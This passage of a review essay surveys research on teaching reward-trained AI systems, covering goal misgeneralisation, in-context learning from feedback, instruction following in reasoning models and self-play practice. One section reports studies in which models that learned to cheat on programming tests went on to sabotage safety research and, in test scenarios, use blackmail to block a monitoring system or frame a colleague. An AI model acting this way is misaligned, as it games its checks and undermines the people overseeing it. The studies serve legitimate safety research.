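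Another of their agents earned points for eating apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into it. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did almost as well as agents trained on 200, because they had experienced situations without monsters during training.

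The agent trained on short episodes had earned some rewards for apples and none for shields, so its experience already contained evidence for the right goal. But there was too little of this evidence for a mistaken preference for shields to hurt its performance much.

People who see only the finished system may not be able to tell whether it misgeneralised its goal or was trained on bad feedback. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. But the people judging its answers were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case, the model learned what they taught it.

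### Making rare cases count

If the revealing cases are rare, one remedy is to look for them and train the agent on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when ordinary training fails and how a different training objective could help. In one of the paper's games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner.

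Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and each maze is worth at most 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, even if it scores nothing in the other mazes. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. The study's first theorem generalises the example: whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy with the wrong goal counts as good enough. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

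The alternative objective uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the policy $\pi$ gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. *Minimax-regret* training is meant to minimise the policy's largest regret on any level. In practice, a second program keeps choosing levels where the policy's regret is high. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, it chooses mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The mouse's regret there is 1, although its average regret over the usual mixture was only 0.01. By the second theorem, if training brings the policy's largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any mixture of the available levels. This simple form of the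 theorem assumes the policy can see the whole level.

The researchers tested both approaches in three simple grid games. They varied the share of revealing levels from zero to 10%, and also ran a comparison in which every level was revealing.

| Game | Intended goal | Goal that usually fits too | Revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
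| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. It created similar levels by making small changes to difficult ones, and used a separate program to calculate the best possible score in each level.

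Outside simple games, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible score in a level. They can instead estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average score in the level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but has never opened more than one and now always opens one. The estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 2, so the program choosing the levels would not prioritize this one. In the game with keys and chests, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. The regret-based methods also generally failed when the starting mixture contained no revealing levels, unless the edits could create some.

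These results concern a first training run with a correct reward, no human teacher and no old goal to displace. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the reward has to be reliable even in rare cases, which may be the ones designers get wrong. Choosing more junctions would not help the racing program until the instructor had supplied a better reward. She might still borrow the idea of searching for the cases where a mistaken goal does the most harm, and use her judgements on those.

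Shah and colleagues describe another possibility, in which engineers could keep several policies that all fit the lessons and ask a teacher whenever the policies disagree. If one policy would wait at a junction and another would pull out, the teacher would say which is right. However, a system that acts alone only when every policy agrees may ask far too often.

### What remains of an earlier goal

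An AI trained to win contests already has a goal before a human starts teaching it. Brown and Young studied this situation with agents that learned one goal and then another. The agents learned both goals from rewards, so a new reward took the place of a human teacher.

Each agent moved around an 8-by-8 maze that contained an object such as a red cross or a blue diamond. It received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, up to a limit of 200 steps. Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

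The researchers then put each of these 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

These agents were not trained to choose between two objects, but a single score for each object predicted most of their choices. The researchers fitted Elo scores, which apply the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

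According to these scores, an agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects, although neither feature brought it any reward in the second stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

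### How a shared feature blocks a new one

Brown and Young explain these results with a small mathematical model. Each colour and shape has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its two weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value $c$, at which point learning stops. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, one stage of training changes the weights $w$ as follows:

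$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{c - v_{\text{old}}}{2}\,\phi$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the value of the new goal before the stage begins, and $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for all the others. When the researchers fitted their full model to the agents, $c$ came to about 1.4. Starting with all the weights at zero, the simplified model gives these results:

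| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the new lesson adds a goal without changing the old one. In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.70, so the red cross starts halfway to its target. Training divides the remaining increase between red and cross, so the cross ends up with half the weight it would have had without the earlier training.

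An agent can score well soon after a lesson without having learned the intended goal. The agents' scores usually fell when their goal changed and then recovered rapidly, but some hardly fell at all because the new goal had a feature that those agents already pursued. An agent that goes to red crosses because they are red will score well while learning little about crosses. Similarly, the instructor could better tell whether the program had learned to obey stop signs at a junction with no other cars, because at a busy one it might stop only to avoid a collision.

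The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others, because the agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, and to crosses most of all. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million weights. The researchers measured its errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower values are better.

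| Way of predicting the agents' choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 |
| Same, but ignoring all except the last goal | 0.204 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 |

Knowing an agent's earlier goal therefore helps a good deal to predict its choices, but knowing which of the two goals came first adds little on average. Order had a clear effect mainly when the goals shared a feature. For instance, crosses often had a higher value if they came first.

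The old preferences may have lasted partly because nothing in the second stage opposed them. In this part of the analysis, each training maze held only the current goal, so an agent never lost reward for still liking blue diamonds. If an unrewarded object is also present, the model predicts that each training step lowers the weights of that object's features in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. If that object is the old goal, training should weaken the old preference. For the racing program, this would mean lessons in which pulling out would gain a place but the instructor still marks it wrong. Brown and Young report persisting values only for agents trained without a second object, so those results don't show how well this remedy works.

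Each agent was trained only once, with one kind of network and one learning method, so individual agents' preferences could partly reflect chance. A maze goal with two separate features is also much simpler than giving way, which depends on signs, distances and other people's intentions.

### Language models that learned to cheat

The nearest test with a language model comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it by reward on tasks where cheating worked. The model could, for example, end a program early so that the tests never ran. The reward was badly specified, because the training software gave full marks for cheating.

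The model also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow fault produces bad behaviour far beyond that fault.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the model preference training with ordinary chat questions. It behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but still misbehaved on tasks where it had to act over many steps, such as working on a codebase. This supports the view that early goals outlast later training. But the model had learned from human text before any of this training, so its bad behaviour may have drawn on ideas in that text as well as on the reward.

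Three remedies worked in the study: preventing the model from cheating, including a wider range of situations in the preference training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during reward training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't follow. The usual explanation is that rewarding permitted cheating doesn't strengthen a general tendency to act against people's wishes.

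In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced part of this with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and described possible cheats in the instructions. They measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat behaved worse than models that never did, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

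Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Some open models trained in 2026 learned to cheat regularly but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, though nobody has established exactly how.

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether people could teach a model beforehand to draw the right lesson from later reward training. They prompted other language models to write about 56,000 documents describing cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weak tests. They trained Llama on these documents before its reward training.

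The teaching worked by every direct measure. The model described cheating favourably when questioned, used the idea in related tasks and defended it in debates. But after reward training, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. By chance alone, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents only once in 126 times.

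In a further test, models trained on documents that linked cheating with particular ethical opinions did show those opinions after learning to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They suspect that their first set of documents strengthened that link. In both tests the models gave the answers their teachers wanted, so no one could tell from those answers how later training would change the models.

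These documents came before the reward training, and no preference training followed. The instructor has to work in the opposite order, teaching the system after its reward training, so two of Anthropic's three remedies come too late for her. She can't prevent the system from learning to cheat or add a prompt to that training, because it has already finished. She can still teach the system in a wider range of situations, including long tasks in which the old behaviour would be advantageous.

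## Can a system be taught by instruction and feedback alone?

Retraining is a lot of work for a lesson as short as "give way here". The instructor would rather tell the racing program what to do, or that its last attempt was wrong, and have it drive differently straight away. Its weights would stay the same, so the lesson couldn't erase its cornering skills. But a network with fixed weights responds to instructions and feedback only if earlier training made its behaviour depend on them.

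### How fixed weights can produce new behaviour

In *in-context learning*, a network with fixed weights adapts to $c$, the record of the episode in its memory or context window. Engineers usually produce it by training the network on many tasks without telling it which task it has been given, so that it earns more reward if it infers the task from the record.

In the ideal case, the network weighs each possible task $z$ by its probability given the record:

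$$P(z \mid c) = \frac{P(z)\,P(c \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,P(c \mid z')}$$

Suppose 95% of the racing program's training drives rewarded winning, 5% rewarded courtesy, and nothing on the road showed which was which. In a race, pulling out is worth 0.6 and holding back is worth 0.4. In a courtesy drive, pulling out is worth 0 and holding back is worth 1. If the program has no evidence about which kind of drive it is in, pulling out averages 0.57 and holding back 0.43, so it pulls out. Now suppose a passenger sounds a buzzer after 90% of rude manoeuvres in courtesy drives, but after only 10% in races. One buzz raises the probability of a courtesy drive from 5% to 32%. Pulling out is then worth about 0.41 and holding back 0.59, so the program waits at the next junction.

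If every training drive had rewarded winning, the starting probability of a courtesy drive would be 0, and no amount of buzzing would raise it. Real networks only approximate this calculation, and they sometimes respond sensibly to evidence unlike any in their training. Still, the calculation shows why variety in the earlier training matters so much. DeepMind's expert-following agent, which remembered a route until the episode ended, had practised on a new hidden order in every episode.

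### Learning the task from a person's movements

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020), a person can teach by joining in the task. A full demonstration often contains more than the learner needs. For example, someone whose robot is unloading a dishwasher may only have to point at the right drawer.

The researchers used Q-learning to train two players together in a small grid that held ten objects of two kinds. Only one player, the principal, could see which kind to collect; the other player was the assistant. Both players gained a point for each object of the right kind collected and lost a point for each wrong one. Each episode lasted ten steps. The players could not send messages, so the principal could inform the assistant only by moving.

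| Average score | Principal alone | Principal and assistant | Assistant also sees the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal moves freely | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each move by the principal costs 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When the penalty for moving was high, the principal often made a single move, or none, and the assistant collected nearly everything. An assistant without a memory collected nothing in the first version of the game. In another version, the players saw only the neighbouring squares, and the principal didn't know whether the assistant needed help. An unsure assistant moved into the principal's view, and the principal stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. Nobody designed this exchange, which works as a question and an answer.

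Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. Each was paired with a different trained assistant and played 20 games with it and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without, a small but statistically clear gain. The trained principals had averaged 4.6 with their own assistants. The shortfall came from the 12% of games in which the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. The average in the other games was 4.7. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants had adapted too closely to how their training partners moved, and they suggest training with a range of partners.

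This experiment tests whether people can teach a reward-trained system whose weights no longer change. But the assistants' reward training was practice at being taught, which is very different from competing against copies of themselves. The lesson was also very small, since the assistant only had to find out which of two fruits to collect.

### A few preferences in place of thousands

A person who can't take part in a task can still judge attempts at it. The reward models described earlier needed hundreds or thousands of judgements for each new behaviour. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) collect most of the judgements in advance, on many related tasks. They train a transformer to read a set of comparisons from a task and act on them, so a new task needs only a few more comparisons and no further training.

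In one version, each comparison is between two possible actions at a single step. In the other, it is between two complete attempts. For complete attempts, the researchers train one reward estimator $R(s,a \mid D)$ for all the tasks, where $D$ is the recorded pair of attempts and the judgement on it, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues. The estimator can give different rewards for the same action as soon as $D$ changes, whereas an ordinary reward model has to learn each task's reward through its weights.

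The tasks included choosing between options of unknown value, finding an invisible goal in a room within 100 steps, and moving a simulated robot hand to an unknown point. On a new task, the model received at most three recorded trajectories with preferences. With step-by-step preferences, the researchers' method beat a model trained on true rewards and optimal actions in the robot task. In the room task, that model usually did better, though the researchers' method matched it when the recorded behaviour was good. Preferences about whole trajectories worked less well, but in the robot task they still beat training from scratch on rewards for 1,000 episodes.

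A program, rather than a person, generated all the preferences from the hidden reward. In the step-by-step version, it favoured whichever action was better in the long run, which a human judge often wouldn't know. Even three trajectories can contain hundreds of such judgements. The test tasks came from the same range as the training tasks, with the goal in a new place, so the results show fast adaptation to a new layout or target within a familiar family of tasks. They are weak evidence of how an AI trained to win contests would handle a new kind of task, because these models learned from preferences or correct actions and had never been trained to win by reward.

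### Telling a language model that it is wrong

A language model can read an explanation, so a teacher can tell it far more than which of two attempts was better. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several models used nearly ideal explanations. When a model got a problem wrong, a second model explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The second model had the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

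The explanations helped a great deal. After ten rounds, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which was 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But no model reached the accuracy that the researchers estimated for a learner that used all the feedback correctly. The best models fell 15 to 25 points short of that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single problem changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

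The researchers had another model sort the remaining unsolved problems by cause, and people who checked samples agreed with it 96% of the time. Bad feedback explained some of the failures, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, 63% to 100% of failures on four benchmarks came from not acting on clear and accurate feedback. The models still answered "yes" more than 95% of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback, so a teacher can't rely on a model's claim that it has understood.

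Models resisted most when they were confident. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. On problems with an entropy near zero, feedback fixed almost none of the errors, while at higher entropies it fixed between 40% and 80%. However, the models had already read feedback before giving these 50 answers. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer after a correction is both confident by this measure and resistant, so the result partly describes the resistance without explaining it. How familiar the topic was and how many steps the problem needed made little difference.

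Making the models vary their answers helped only slightly. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those already known to be wrong helped more, but the models still fell short. *Feedback Friction* doesn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show whether reward training causes the resistance.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 cover later models, though neither repeats the experiment exactly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. In one condition, the models learned only whether each answer was correct and could submit up to 999 times, though the software ended a run after three submissions in a row that meant the same thing. Submitting repeatedly improved results on all five main benchmarks. Learning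 whether an answer was correct mattered most on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it could guide the next attempt. The models therefore made some use of being told only that an answer was wrong, but the study didn't test explanations.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found much less resistance to feedback than *Feedback Friction* had reported. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance by changing a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the altered answers with or without simulated user feedback. They also tried feedback from real conversations.

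| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The figures for real conversations are less reliable. A model labeled each fault as fixed or not, and its agreement with human checkers was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. Correcting one planted fault is easier than solving a competition problem, so the two sets of results don't conflict. People seem able to correct a specific mistake fairly reliably but have more trouble steering a model through a problem it can't solve.

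Engineers may also overlook lessons that worked, because an automatic judge often misses the fault that a person had to point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the real conversations in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the fault only when it had the person's feedback. When a stronger model was asked to choose the better of the revisions made with and without the feedback, it chose the correct one only 34% of the time.

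### Rewarding a model for taking a hint

Reward for correct answers gives a model no direct reason to get better at using corrections. Suppose it solves a problem on the first attempt with probability $p$, and after a teacher's hint it corrects a wrong answer with probability $q$. If training allows one attempt, the average reward is $p$, whatever $q$ is. If training includes the hint and a second attempt, the average reward is

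$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

An increase of 0.1 in $q$ now adds 0.07 to the reward when $p = 0.3$, but only 0.005 when $p = 0.95$, so even this training does little for a model that rarely needs help. For a similar reason, DeepMind's expert-following agent stopped relying on the expert once it could find the route alone.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models on exchanges of this kind. The teacher was another copy of the model, with instructions not to give the answer away. It could see either the solution or the results of software tests. The student received a reward of 1 if it reached the correct answer before the turns ran out, and 0 otherwise.

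Without such training, GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models left many hard problems unsolved after several turns of feedback. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on mathematics in three ways: copying solutions, ordinary reward training, and training with a teacher. All three improved its first attempts by similar amounts, but only the model trained with a teacher pulled further ahead as the feedback continued. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, ordinary reward training barely improved on the original model, while training with a teacher helped on the later turns.

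After training with a teacher on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test with feedback. It also improved at puzzles, mazes, poker and Wordle. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answers. When the researchers also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments, it became better at correcting itself with no teacher present. That task resembles the prediction task in Goal Cycle, and Jaques worked on both projects.

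The comparison tested a reward-trained model with a teacher after training, and the results support the view that learning from a teacher is a separate skill. Ordinary reward training didn't make the model unteachable, but it added little to the model's ability to use corrections. The teachers were programs, and people give vaguer feedback. In one example from the paper, a leading model was asked to "be concise" after giving a long explanation. It replied that it would be brief in future but didn't shorten the explanation.

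On programming tasks, reasoning can make feedback more useful. According to *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over several rounds of reports on what happened when their code ran. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't reason at length before answering, mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. Error reports from code are exact and hard to misread, so this doesn't show that reasoning models make better use of advice from people.

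### Following instructions through long reasoning

Reasoning models have more trouble with instructions that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one, two or three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems. A model might have to avoid commas, answer in Chinese or end with a set phrase, and a program checked whether it had complied. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems.

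To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers trained several models on mathematics in different ways and tested them again. The table shows the results for two of them. "Obeyed" is the percentage of problems on which a model followed every instruction.

| Training on mathematics | 1.5B model: obeyed | 1.5B model: mathematics | 7B model: obeyed | 7B model: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
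| None | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Examples | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Examples, then reward | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reward only | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reward only, with a bonus for format | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

In these two models, copying another model's long solutions did more damage than reward training, though the paper's title attributes the damage to reasoning in general. With reward training alone, the smaller model lost only two problems out of 420. The larger one lost 23, and a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer recovered most of that loss. These models followed few instructions to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show what reward training does to a model that already follows them well.

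Fu, Gu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes models follow fewer instructions because it puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. They used rewards to train another small model with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed slightly more instructions than before training (19.0% against 17.1%) but got worse at mathematics. With a limit of 8,000, it got better at mathematics but followed fewer instructions (14.3%).

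Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning also raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed it from 43.8% to 59.3%, though its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The driving instructor could similarly remind the program shortly before each junction.

A teacher may also want to change how a model reasons, not just what its answer looks like. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning, such as which language to use or how long to reason. The open models it tested, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than a quarter of cases, and less often on harder problems. Both sets of results are from 2025 models, and later models may well do better.

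### What human text adds

A language model is much easier to teach than an agent that has only played games, at least when the lesson can be put into words, because it was trained on a broad range of human text. Woodward's assistants needed joint practice before a person could tell them which of two fruits to collect, and they still misunderstood 12% of the time. A language model can respond to an instruction it was never rewarded for following because its training text contains many requests, explanations and rules. Nobody has tested the two kinds of system on the same lesson, but the racing program has no input for words. Its owners would have to connect it to a language model or build the driver around one, as Google DeepMind did with its game-playing agent SIMA 2.

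Training on human text also gives a model habits that a lesson has to overcome. In one test, *Feedback Friction* asked models to multiply ordinary-looking numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which counts in sixteens. No model got more than 20% right after ten rounds of feedback, although both Claude models learned to do ordinary five-digit multiplication almost perfectly. The feedback was also worse than for ordinary multiplication, because the model that wrote it struggled with the unfamiliar arithmetic too. Still, the result suggests that when a new environment looks familiar but follows different rules, a model may keep applying the old rules even after a teacher has stated the new ones.

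### When the context ends

Woodward and colleagues' software reset the assistant's memory after every game, so each person had to show it the right fruit again in the next one. A language model starts each new conversation without the lessons of the last, unless other software has stored them. A lesson can also disappear during one long task. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the software replaced earlier parts of a run with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens, and any correction the summary omitted would no longer affect the model.

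One advantage of losing the lesson is that bad lessons disappear too, and the program keeps all its old skills. A short rule is also easy to save and reuse. The instructor could put "wait at every junction unless the road is clear" in the context before each drive, although she would still need to check that the program followed it. If someone leaves the rule out, the program drives with the habits it learned from racing. A skill that takes hours of correction to teach is harder to write down, and engineers would probably have to train it into the weights, for example by self-distillation.

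## Is a human teacher needed when the system can practise?

Some skills that are hard to write down can be learned without a teacher. The racing program learned to corner by driving, without anyone explaining how. Its owners could let it practise in a simulated town too, much as Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn most of what they know. Practice has replaced human examples completely in some games, but in others it has produced expert players that people can't work with.

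### Go without human games

DeepMind trained a network in its Go program AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through self-play. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves in 2017 and never saw a human game. Within days it played a match against the version that had beaten Lee and won every game.

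A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero soon played better Go. It rediscovered many of the opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later abandoned some of them. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need human examples, and relying on them might have limited it.

Go suits practice unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any move without a real board. Every game ends with a winner that software can identify, and playing another game takes only computing time. The simulated town has none of these advantages in full. Its tyres and pedestrians only approximate real ones, and no rule defines what counts as winning at a junction. Practising on real roads instead would put people at risk.

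Go also has only two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If $V(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, the best result that a player can guarantee is

$$v = \max_\pi \min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma)$$

A policy that achieves $v$ does at least that well on average against anyone, so it needs no information about how people play. Self-play pushes a program towards such a policy but may not get it there, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed. But the guarantee explains why a program that has played only copies of itself can beat a human champion the first time they play.

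### Practising in an unfamiliar game

Most new environments have no built-in score. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that practised in a game for which nobody had written a reward. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, like a human player.

The agent first learned from people. The team took a small Gemini model, already trained on large amounts of text and images, and trained it on recordings of people playing a group of games, paired with instructions such as "craft a stone axe". The team then used rewards to train it in the same games, on tasks that software could check. People had suggested most of the tasks.

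In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In each of two games left out of the training, SIMA 2 did better than SIMA 1 by over 10%. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, and SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50.

On their first attempts, people who had never played these games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game. These percentages can't be compared with the 26 kinds of task, because an agent can complete a kind of task without doing so reliably. When they failed, people were more likely to have run out of time and agents to have explored badly. The team had trouble finding beginners to measure, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

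Without the game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and a larger one at 7.0%. Although the models had learned a lot about the world from human text and pictures, they had learned very little about how to act in it.

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any recordings of people playing that game:

1. A Gemini model looked at the current state of the game and set a task that seemed achievable.
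2. The agent attempted the task.
3. Another Gemini model watched the video and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. The team trained the agent on the scored attempts, and the cycle began again.

To measure progress, the team first replaced the changing tasks with a fixed set that included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and on average it outscored people who had played ASKA for several hours.

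But the model that scored these final results had also supplied the reward during practice. If the agent had learned to exploit that model's mistakes, its scores would have risen even if it hadn't improved at the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues' agents exploited a frozen reward model in this way while their real scores collapsed. A second test makes that explanation less likely for SIMA 2. After practising on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed a person's instructions through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than before practice and built a shelter within an hour, which it couldn't have done just by exploiting a scoring model's mistakes.

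The team tried the same kind of practice in Genie 3, a model that generates realistic-looking worlds to explore. The agent practised finding things in city scenes, and afterwards did better on most tasks in natural scenes as well. Gemini scored those results too.

### Who was the teacher?

No human had to demonstrate ASKA, so practice did replace one kind of teaching. But SIMA 2 was not trained to win contests. It had learned from human text and play before it received any reward, and the models that took the teacher's place by setting and scoring its tasks had also learned from human data. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings, and instructed the task-setting model to focus on skills that advance the game.

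The racing program's owners could copy this arrangement by having a language model watch the program at simulated junctions and mark its driving. Such a model would already have information about traffic law and ordinary courtesy, and could mark thousands of drives a day. But it could repeat the same mistake across many of those drives, so the instructor would still need to check a sample of its marks.

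Learning to act also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. The table shows how its scores on three tests changed, as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After training on human play | After reward training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Difficult science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Losing a quarter of the mathematics score is substantial, although the team describes these losses as modest. Later reward training recovered some of the mathematics loss and made the other two losses slightly worse.

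*SIMA 2* reports that its agent still struggles with long tasks that take many steps of reasoning, with precise movements, and with complicated scenes. The agent remembers only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would slow its reactions. Fighting was one of its weaker skills, partly because it requires split-second control.

Newer models can keep going for much longer. *ИИ-агенты новой модели Google Gemini 4 Argon прошли Minecraft* (2026), a Russian news report on a Google paper, describes four agents that entered a randomly generated Minecraft world with no assigned task. They exchanged information and warnings in the game's chat, shared resources and divided up the work. After 27 hours they killed the Ender Dragon, which players regard as finishing the game. This is impressive evidence of what agents can do without an instructor, but it doesn't show that they discovered the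 goal through practice, because people have written a huge amount about Minecraft, including that players are supposed to kill the dragon.

### Games without instructions

Researchers can reduce the influence of such background knowledge by inventing games that nobody has written about. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation did this for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from a few actions. A language model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win. It has to discover what the controls do and what completes a level, then apply what it has learned to harder levels.

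The score depends on how quickly it does this. If a good human player needed $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is essentially

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

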